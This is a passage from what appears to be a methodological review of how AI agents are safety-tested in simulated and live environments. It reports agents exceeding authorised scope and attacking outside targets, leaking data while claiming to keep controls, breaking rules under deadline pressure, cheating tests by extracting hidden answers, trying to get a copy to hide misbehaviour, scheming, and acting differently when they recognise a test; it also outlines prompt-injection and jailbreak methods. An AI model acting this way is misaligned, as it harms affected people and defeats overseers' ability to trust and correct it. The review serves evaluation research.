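AgentHarm and AgentDojo both use scripted tools, which are small programs that return prepared data or update a stored record. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks that take several tool calls, while AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the agent through the data it reads. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 per cent of the harmful tasks with no jailbreak, as Li and colleagues report in their review of agent benchmarks, and 73 per cent with a standard jailbreak template. A scripted tool gives the same reply to the same call every time, which makes runs easier to compare. However, the agent can do only what the script's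 author thought of. If the hospital's export tool accepts only two destinations, the test cannot show whether the assistant would have put the records in a third.

A more realistic environment runs working software inside containers, which are isolated packages that keep a program away from the rest of the computer. OpenAgentSafety does this for 350 tasks covering web pages, file systems, command lines and code, and its tools actually perform the operations that the agent requests. BeSafe-Bench uses working copies of an online shop, a forum, a site for software developers and a content management system, and it starts every run from a fresh snapshot so that damage can't carry over to the next. Agents in such environments can find routes that the testers never considered. However, working software doesn't reproduce a whole organisation. Zero Energy, for example, ran real Windows systems but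 had no real users, no security staff and none of the cloud identity services that most companies rely on.

At the highest level, the agent uses live services. In 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. It also switched off the developers' cyber safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, some of which affected real people outside the test. Scientific American reported that some prompts were misconfigured, but that in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring the runs in real time.

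The incident shows why most testers stop at a lower level. Li and colleagues found that the core agent benchmarks mostly run in sandboxes, which are sealed-off test systems. Testing on live services did not remove one of the main uncertainties of simulation. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that AISI could not determine whether the agents understood they were dealing with the real world or thought it was part of a fictional test.

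### Scenarios written by another model

Building environments by hand is slow. Luo and colleagues wrote all 210 of Workerville's tasks themselves and had three experts cross-review them. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models for most of this work. An "auditor" model simulates a situation around the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts, according to an Anthropic announcement that Awesome AI Field Notes reposted. The judge looks for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. For the hospital, a tester could describe the situation briefly and let the auditor invent the researcher, the deadline and the conversation.

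The weakness of this approach is that an invented hospital may not be convincing, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Much of Petri's development has dealt with this problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic. Version 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run a test with the model's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software used with it in practice. Version 3.0 also connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, at the same time. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

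Some outside evidence supports Petri's realism. AISI used it to simulate an AI laboratory and test whether four models, acting as coding assistants, would sabotage safety research. Nexairi Mentis reported that the models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use. AISI confirmed no instances of sabotage. Anthropic says its earlier auditing agents could "reliably flag misaligned behaviors", though this is a developer's claim about its own method. Realism and scoring accuracy need separate checks, because a judge can misread a realistic transcript. An auditor that adapts to each reply will also have different conversations with different models, so part of the difference in their scores may come from the auditor.

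Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HEV Generative Sandbox*, use a similar division of labour for conversations without tools. One model writes scenarios based on texts from a field such as law or medicine, another plays the user, and a third audits the answers. The simulated user may be an ordinary person, someone who garbles the input, an attacker, or a baseline user with all the safety filters switched on. The team estimates risk as the expected value of three quantities multiplied together:

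risk = E[how often the situation arises × how likely it is to lead to a hazardous exchange × how likely the answer is to be harmful]

In these tests, attackers raised the overall risk to 4.3 times that of the baseline user. A test with only one kind of user would not show this difference. But the overall risk for a real service depends on what share of its users are attackers, which a simulation cannot determine.

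### State checks and judges

The polite refusal at step 5 does not affect the state check, which gives the same result every time testers run it on the same log. However, a state check finds only what its author listed. If the assistant had typed the patients' names into a message instead of exporting a file, the hospital's check would have returned "safe".

An LLM judge that reads the whole trajectory can catch the typed names. It can also assess things that leave no clear trace in the state, such as whether an agent lied about finishing its work. Luo and colleagues use three judges in Workerville: one for unauthorised disclosure, one for harmful operations such as moving funds without approval, and one for work that the agent quietly did badly. Each judge receives the task's criteria, the messages, the tool calls with their results, and the changes to the environment. It also receives the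 three most similar cases from a bank of human-labelled runs.

On 200 runs each, half of them unsafe, the judges agreed with human labels on 98.0 per cent of disclosures, 97.5 per cent of harmful operations and 95.0 per cent of cases of poor work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported far worse figures for judges of single answers. The logs probably explain part of the difference, since it is easier to decide whether a recorded email contains a secret than whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous. However, the labelled cases come from Workerville's own runs, and members of the research team labelled them, so the judges may be less accurate in another environment.

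Even an accurate judge can measure rare failures poorly. When the agent's colleagues gave protective advice, the disclosure judge flagged 2.4 per cent of runs. If it misjudges 2 per cent of safe runs and 2 per cent of unsafe ones, correcting for these errors gives a true rate of only about 0.4 per cent. With harmful colleagues, the judge flagged 23.4 per cent, which the same correction lowers only to about 22 per cent. Workerville's large differences are therefore fairly reliable, but its lowest rates may consist mostly of the judge's mistakes.

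Some benchmarks use both kinds of scorer. *BeSafe-Bench* uses rules to check for specific strings, entities or object positions, and GPT-5 for cases where the wording or the situation varies too much for a rule. A team that combines scorers has to decide how to resolve disagreements between them. A sensible approach is to use the log to determine whether an action took place and the judge to determine whether it was acceptable in context.

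*BeSafe-Bench* also records whether the agent finished its task. A safety rate alone would not distinguish a careful agent from one that cannot use the software. All 13 agents tested completed fewer than 40 per cent of the tasks safely. In the worst case, the agent finished the task but broke a safety rule in 41 per cent of tasks.

### Actions, outcomes and patterns

Two scorers can read the same log correctly and still disagree because they count different things. For example, they could disagree about the hospital run if it ended slightly differently.

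| What happens from step 4 | Search of the messages for a refusal | Check of attempted calls | Check of completed actions | Check of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export succeeds | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The export tool returns an error | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| The export succeeds and the assistant later deletes the file | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

Published tests differ on whether to count attempted actions or only completed ones. Cartagena and Teixeira counted forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. Luo and colleagues count only completed actions, so a failed transfer of patient records does not make a run unsafe in Workerville. Both choices are reasonable. Counting attempts gives better evidence of what the model tends to do, since an export that fails because the tool crashed is no evidence that the assistant behaved well. Completed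 actions are better evidence of the harm that the whole system would cause, including any access controls that block the model. The final state alone is poor evidence of whether a leak occurred, since somebody may have copied the file before the assistant deleted it.

Averaging over a run can give yet another verdict. Jiang and Tang measure safety adherence by taking the share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfies at each step and averaging it over the T steps of the run:

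adherence = (1/T) × Σ (constraints satisfied at step t / constraints that apply at step t)

If four constraints apply at every step of the hospital run and the export breaks one of them, adherence is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 1) / 5 = 0.95. This score is high even though the assistant exposed 240 patients' data. The average is useful for showing a gradual decline over a long run, but it should not replace a count of serious failures.

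Some problems appear only across many runs. A single export might be due to chance, but exports in eight of 20 runs with a deadline and one of 20 without would suggest that the deadline matters. Comparing runs could also show that an assistant grants borderline requests from senior doctors but refuses the same requests from nurses, even if each decision seems defensible on its own.

### What the surroundings do to an agent

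Workerville provides some of the clearest evidence that an agent's surroundings affect its safety, because it varies those surroundings while keeping the tasks fixed. Luo and colleagues ran 210 tasks in each of 16 organisational settings, which gave each model 3,360 challenges. Each task's goal, files and built-in risks stayed the same across settings. Only the supervisor's messages, the advice of other agents and the agent's stored memories of past events varied, and each of these could be protective, neutral or harmful.

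In the neutral setting, the six models behaved unsafely in an average of 26.7 per cent of runs. Replacing a protective supervisor with a harmful one raised the unsafe rate by 42.7 percentage points. Making the same change to colleagues raised it by 39.8 points, and to memories by 33.5 points. Each change made all six models less safe, although by different amounts.

In one pair of runs, for example, Qwen 3.5 Plus had to coordinate the release of a bundle of documents without disclosing internal notes. When its colleagues recommended caution, it checked the approvals and sent short status updates. When they recommended speed, it ran a forbidden disclosure procedure at all five steps, sending five emails to outsiders and transferring 600 units of money. Throughout, it wrote in its messages that it was preserving the controls.

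Disclosure rose from 16.5 per cent of runs with no harmful influence to 60.1 per cent with two, then fell to 50.3 per cent with all three. Luo and colleagues suggest that further harmful cues may add little once such cues dominate, and may conflict with each other, but they leave the cause open. In runs with harmful memories, adding a protective supervisor and protective colleagues raised the overall unsafe rate by 14.5 points. It is hard to see why good advice would do this, though the wording of that setting may be partly responsible.

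A harmful supervisor in Workerville treats the agent badly and tells it to act before verification, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. The supervisor is also the user who set the task. Some of the 42.7-point supervisor effect must therefore reflect obedience to unsafe orders, which a single prompt could test to some extent. The effects of colleagues and memories are more distinctive evidence for simulation because they come from sources other than the user. Luo and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and setting only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain effects this large across 210 tasks.

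Pressure can also come from the task itself. Jiang and Tang adapted existing tests of travel planning, web use and tool use, and added a medical scenario, so that the goal was hard or impossible to reach within the rules. In one case, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 under a rule that forbade flying. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, retried several times, and then decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the urgent wording was removed, the agent still had no permitted way to arrive on time, but it refused.

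High pressure reduced GPT-4o's safety adherence from 0.711 to 0.545 and raised the share of goals it achieved from 0.609 to 0.690. The agent became more successful by breaking rules, so a test that measured only task success would have recorded an improvement. Telling GPT-4o to review its plan for violations didn't help, as its adherence under pressure was still only 0.529. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall in adherence, from 0.692 to 0.468, but unlike GPT-4o, it achieved fewer of its goals under pressure.

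Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models make better excuses. Their results support this only loosely. Llama 3 70B justified its violations more elaborately than either of the smaller Qwen models, yet its adherence fell the least of the five, by 0.034. Jiang and Tang also describe their results as a lower bound on the risk in real use, because the stakes in the simulation were only words. But real stakes could just as well make an agent more cautious. All the models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

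On 28 September 2026, AISI published simulated tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model, without being asked, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

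The simulated user may have contributed to the result. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and the simulated user automatically replied that it should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no, and Astra might then not have attacked. The older models never asked, so they never received this encouragement. A fairer comparison would include runs in which the simulated user refused permission.

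AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings were artificial. The institute based the test on earlier incidents and warns that this approach can miss kinds of failure that no previous model has shown. The 29.2 per cent figure was measured with the classifiers off, so it reflects what the model attempts and achieves in this environment. The released product has further barriers.

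OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. The two results can both be correct, because "going out of scope" depends on which targets the model can reach, how the instructions are worded and what the scorer counts as a violation. Neither test gives a general rate at which Astra exceeds its instructions, and a buyer who saw only one result would misjudge how strong the evidence is.

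## Where simulation environments give wrong answers

Even when testers are clear about what they are counting, a simulation may record a danger that could not arise with real software. It may also miss a real danger because the agent lacked the skill to do the damage, the attack was out of date, or the model detected that it was being tested. Testers can reduce most of these errors, but doing so often makes the tests slower or less repeatable.

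### Imitated tools

ToolEmu, the environment in which a language model imitates the tools, has 144 test cases covering 36 toolkits and nine types of risk. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which used ToolEmu to study whether agents are safer when they can quit a task, the user in each case means no harm but leaves something important out of the instructions. The model imitating the tools is told what is missing and which actions would be risky, and it invents circumstances that make a failure more likely. For example, if a hospital user asked the assistant to "send the trial data to our partner", the model might invent two partners with similar names.

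The simulated system might report a successful export that the hospital's real system would have blocked, or lose track of a file it created four steps earlier. An LLM judge could then find a failure in a run that could not have happened in the real one.

Ruan and colleagues, who built ToolEmu, had people check the failures it flagged. Li and colleagues report that the check confirmed 68.8 per cent of them as real-world risks. The other 31.2 per cent is the share of flags that were wrong, FP / (FP + TP). Some later papers mistakenly call this ToolEmu's false positive rate. That rate is the share of safe runs that a scorer flags, FP / (FP + TN), and cannot be calculated from flagged runs alone.

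The share of flagged runs that are safe can be very different from the share of safe runs that are flagged. ToolEmu found failures in 23.9 per cent of runs even for the safest agent. If it flagged 31.2 per cent of safe runs, an agent that never did anything wrong would have scored worse than the safest agent did. In 1,000 runs by the safest agent, ToolEmu would flag 239, and about 164 of those would be real failures if the overall figure of 68.8 per cent applied to this agent. The remaining 75 would be about 9 per cent of the 836 safe runs, assuming that the judge missed no failures. The agent's failure rate would then fall from 23.9 to about 16 per cent.

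ToolEmu's judge agreed only moderately with people, with a kappa of 0.478, while several studies of judges that grade single answers found values of about 0.8. Grading an agent's run is probably harder, because the harm depends on how real software and people would have reacted. ToolEmu also deliberately puts the agent in unlucky circumstances, so its failure rates do not estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

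One remedy is to check the imitation. *SynthTools* (2025), a framework for generating imitation tools, uses an LLM judge to detect inconsistent replies and trigger a retry. In a validation test, the judge was right in 680 of 698 cases. However, such a check depends on the tool's description. If the description leaves out the hospital's access controls, the imitation will probably leave them out too, and the judge will have no basis for flagging the omission. Testers who find a serious failure with imitated tools should try to reproduce it with working software before they rely on it.

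### Simulated users

Language models often also play the people in a simulation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that there were still few direct comparisons between simulated and real users in interactive settings. Two larger studies followed in 2026, both based on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 human users with users simulated by 31 language models, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. The models also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did.

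In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the results. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test that used only simulated users could miss problems that affect these groups.

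Both studies measured success at ordinary tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety, but they do suggest where safety simulations might go wrong. A simulated researcher who gives up after one polite refusal would make the hospital assistant look safer than it is, since a real researcher with a deadline may well argue. But a simulator instructed to keep attacking may be more persistent than almost any real member of staff.

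*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends reserving simulated users for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons, and using separate tests with people to check claims about real users. For a safety test, that could mean running every scenario with two or three different simulators and having people play the user in a sample of the scenarios. If the unsafe rate varies a lot between simulators, testers should publish the range.

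### A world that waits for the model

Many simulations pause while the model generates its next action. This rarely matters for an assistant that works with documents, although a manager could withdraw someone's permission after the assistant checks it and before the assistant exports the document. The pause matters much more for a robot, because real people and vehicles keep moving while the model runs.

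*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated delivery robot to compare a world that freezes while the model decides with one that keeps moving. Eight models that can read images steered the robot along 36 routes in five simulated cities, choosing at each step from 16 moves, turns and waits. Each model ran the hardest version of every route under both conditions. A run counted as a safe success only if the robot arrived without colliding with anything, running into a hazard such as a patch of oil, or committing a traffic violation.

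| | World paused during decisions | World kept moving |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Safe success | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The ranking of the models changed too. Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused world and Fable had the fewest in the moving one, while Grok went from relatively few collisions to the most. A paused simulation can therefore mislead even someone who only wants to know which model is safer.

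Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the instructions along with the timing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. In the moving world, the prompt warned that time was critical and that longer moves brought more risk. In the paused world, it told the models that thinking carried no risk. The share of four-metre moves fell from 32.7 per cent in the paused world to 15.2 per cent in the moving world, and six of the eight models still preferred shorter moves after the team accounted for closer pedestrians and more collision warnings. Shorter moves require more decisions, and each decision gives someone another chance to walk into the robot. The warning about longer moves may therefore have increased collisions.

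Even so, the prompt cannot explain the main result. About 84 per cent of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was deciding, and such collisions are impossible when the world is paused. The exact count is less reliable, because the simulator can count one long contact several times and its pedestrians follow scripts, whereas real pedestrians might step around a stationary robot.

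The same experiment shows how pausing a simulation while the model decides can make a harmful change look like an improvement, because the test misses collisions that would happen during decisions. When the team increased the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions during action fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

Testers can fix this by letting the simulated clock run while the model computes its response, preferably using identical prompts in any comparison. The results are then harder to reproduce because they depend partly on the speed of the company's servers, so testers should report response times along with the safety results.

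### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for fixed prompts too, but especially for simulations, because their main advantage is supposed to be realism. A capable model may recognize a simulated hospital as a test if it has only five patients and an export tool that was obviously put there to tempt it.

Researchers can measure this awareness by asking models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites Needham and colleagues' finding that frontier models can do this substantially better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) updates the method by adjusting the question to each model that does the classifying, and reports how easy each benchmark is to detect. But the question itself introduces the idea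 of a test. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer does not show whether the model had recognised the test during the original task.

Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test", but these are fairly rare. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models in four conditions, and for 11 of them the rate of such remarks stayed below 5 per cent in every condition. The average was 2.7 per cent when the researchers put a cue about preferences in the user's message and 0.9 per cent when they put it in a tool's output. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate but says that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing it down. A low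 rate is therefore weak evidence that a model was unaware of being tested.

A more direct method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. Probes can distinguish test-like contexts from real ones, but outside testers often can't access a commercial model's internals. Detecting the difference with a probe also doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

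A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments on this, with mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted passages about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their benchmark behaviour. However, Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5 on the FORTRESS safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about evaluation made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from models noticing the test.

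Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal representation of being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that this shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied across models. The results may conflict partly because several abilities are involved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A model may therefore be good at recognising tests but behave the same way whether or not it recognises one.

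The possible error is easy to write down. If a model recognises a test in a share a of the runs, then:

measured unsafe rate = a × unsafe rate when aware + (1 − a) × unsafe rate when unaware

If the hospital assistant recognises the test in 40 per cent of runs, and exports the records in 1 per cent of those runs and 11 per cent of the rest, the testers would measure an unsafe rate of 7 per cent. With real staff, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 11 per cent. In practice, the testers can't correct their measurement because they don't know how often the assistant recognises the test or how often it exports the records in each case.

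Researchers can remove the runs in which the model mentions a test and recalculate the result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* did this and found that the effect it was studying persisted. This check is useful, but it keeps every run in which the model recognised the test without saying so. Those runs can matter. The review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes models that, after training on documents about how evaluations work, scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

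In steering, testers adjust a model's internal activations so that it treats the test as real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used steering to make it behave as it did with real users. Because they had created this difference through training, they knew what behaviour the steering should produce. With an ordinary model, testers don't know this, so it's hard to tell whether steering has revealed the model's normal behaviour or caused new behaviour.

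*A Calibrated Instrument*, citing an Anthropic document, reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That seems sensible when testers have no estimate of how much the recognition affected the results.

### Incapacity that looks like safety

An agent can also pass a safety test because it is bad at using software. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of a software development site and a discussion forum. The user asked the agent to do something simple, such as comment on a post. An attacker with only an ordinary user's permissions had left instructions on the site for the agent to do something harmful, such as delete the user's project or change the email address on the account.

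The team scored each of the 84 cases in two ways. An LLM judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task, and a state check tested whether the attacker had achieved his goal. Depending on the agent, the attacks diverted it in about 17 to 86 per cent of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17 per cent. Four of the results show why both scores are needed.

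| Agent | Attack diverted it | Attacker's goal achieved | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, instructions in system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a warning about attacks | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling version | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, text pages, with a warning about attacks | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |

The state check gives GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o the same perfect result, but GPT-4o usually ignored the attack and finished the user's work. GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker more than half the time, but failed to finish the attacker's task and usually failed to finish the user's as well. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". When an attack diverted o1, the most capable of these agents at ordinary web tasks, o1 was more likely to finish the attacker's task.

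Mistakes by the LLM judge could explain part of the gap between the two scores, but people who labelled one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand also found that it began following the attacker in nearly half the cases. The models are old now, and agents have become much better at using websites. A low rate of completed attacks in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a diverted agent could do today.

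An agent may also pass because it never sees the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can complete one of WASP's tasks, which is to comment "we are working on it", without reading the text that contains the malicious instructions. Its version of the test makes the right comment depend on whether the text mentions a critical loss of data, so the agent has to read it. It also replaces the malicious post's original title, "A note from a gentleman thief", which hinted at the attack.

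Testers can account for an agent's incapacity by recording attempted as well as completed harm, and by reporting how much legitimate work the agent finishes. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports task completion for a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model controlling the computer. With one model on one benchmark, the defended agent completed 86.2 per cent of tasks with no successful attacks, while an agent using an earlier defence of the same general kind completed 18.5 per cent.

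Testers can check whether the software around an agent would stop an attack without relying on the agent's competence. *ceLLMate* (2025), which limits what an agent can do in a browser, replaced the agent with 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals directly. If access controls stop a script that makes no mistakes, they should also stop an error-prone agent that attempts the same actions. The hospital could do the same by scripting the forbidden export and checking that its database blocks it.

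### Small changes to the set-up

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user would not approve of. In a simulated test by Hopman and colleagues (2026), removing one tool from the environment cut the rate of scheming from 59 to 3 per cent. If the agent needed that tool to carry out its scheme, much of the drop reflects a lost opportunity and may be weak evidence about the model's inclinations. Either way, neither figure can serve as the model's general rate of scheming.

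An attack's measured success rate can depend on a setup detail that few readers of a headline result would think to check. WASP tested o1 with the description of its web tools in either the "system" message or the "developer" message, both of which developers use for standing instructions. The attacks diverted o1 in 85.7 per cent of cases when the description was in the system message and 58.3 per cent when it was in the developer message.

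This sensitivity is not always an error, since real deployments also differ in their tools and prompts. The mistake is to generalise from one arrangement. *SchemeArena* (2026) instead builds scenarios whose factors researchers can change separately. It distinguishes the conditions under which agents scheme on their own from those that let them succeed at it with guidance, and tests whether knowing they are monitored discourages them. GPT-4o simulates the tools for every model and setting, so the simulator is the same in each comparison, though it may still be unrealistic.

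For the hospital, a modest version would be enough to show whether a result is fragile. The testers could run the same request with and without the export tool, with two wordings of the standing instructions, and with and without an approvals log. If the unsafe rate ranges from 3 to 50 per cent, they have learned what the assistant's safety depends on and should be reluctant to publish an average.

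### Attacks that stay the same

A simulation can respond to everything an agent does and still use the same attacks every time. AgentDojo, for example, comes with a built-in set of malicious instructions. A developer can make an agent resist those instructions without making it resist an attacker who thinks of new ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed the size of this problem in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes CAISI's tests on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI and AISI developed new attacks on one group of user tasks, then tried them on held-back tasks. The strongest built-in attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other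 three environments, so they were not just exploiting a quirk of the tasks used to develop them.

The 11 per cent correctly measured how the model handled known attacks, but it would have been a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Repeating attacks also raised their average success rate, from 57 to 80 per cent when CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. That average covers tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately as well.

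Later work also found that fixed attacks can make defences look stronger than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which the attacker revises the wording after seeing how the defended agent responds. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Against some defences, fixed attacks rarely succeeded but adaptive ones succeeded up to half the time.

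A very low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time with no defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would look excellent. Testers should always include the undefended agent, because an attack that fails against it cannot show whether a defence works. AutoDojo's own attacks again succeeded at a meaningful rate against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack. They did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defences because AutoDojo requires each new attack to differ from the originals.

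Adaptive attacks can also mislead, because the search for a good attack can fail. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, tried an automatic attack optimiser against its agents, but the optimiser could not improve its attacks because it received no signal about which attempts were more promising. The paper does not count the failed search as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to attacks that an adversary chooses without studying the model. This is the right way to report such a result, but it is fairly rare.

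Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same test. If testers adapt the attack to each model, a difference in scores may reflect the time they spent or their luck. The most informative report would include results from both kinds of attack and the number of attempts testers had for each model.

### Models that act on the test itself

A model that can run commands may find bugs in the test environment and exploit them to pass a test without doing the task. Testers have to decide how to score such a run, and their decision can change the result more than anything about the model.

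METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It was measuring Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

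METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

There are plausible reasons to count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, to count it as a success, or to discard it. The model has not done the task as set, but counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it seems neutral but may remove the hardest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust, and it judged, partly from other benchmark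 results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

This was a test of capability, but a safety test can have the same problem. If the hospital assistant could read the state check, it might deliberately leak the names by a route the check does not cover. Tampering is itself an important finding in a safety test, so evaluators should always record it in its own category rather than count it as a pass or a failure, or discard it. METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate from one set-up may not apply to another.

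Cheating that testers can see is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI told METR about incidents in its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took their discovery as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse incidents. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

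Agents may also act outside the simulation, as they did in AISI's network tests with internet access. This can do harm, and it can also make the measurement wrong, because a state check that covers only the simulated network can return "safe" for a run in which the agent did damage elsewhere. Testers need a separate record of all traffic that leaves the environment, someone watching that traffic during the run, and a way to cut the connection. They also need to decide beforehand whether leaving the environment counts as a failure if the instructions were unclear about its boundaries.

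## The same harmful request tested in text and with tools

The most direct way to find out whether a text test predicts an agent's actions is to give one model the same harmful request with and without tools. A few teams have done this, mostly with mock tools and short runs. Their experiments show what changes when a model can act, but much less about long tasks in a realistic environment.

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), an early and often cited paper, introduced 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, which are language models that operate a web browser. When people rewrote the requests to get past refusals, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one based on o1-preview attempted 63, even though the underlying models refuse such requests as chatbots.

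However, the chatbot did not refuse everything. When the user simply asked, GPT-4o's attack success rate on these tasks was 12 per cent in chat and 74 per cent as a browser agent, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). This is a fairer comparison because the figure of 98 includes the effect of the rewriting, and the difference is still very large. The survey also cites Chiang and colleagues, whose web agent failed to refuse 46.6 per cent of malicious tasks that the same model always refused on its own.

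### A refusal and a forbidden call in one run

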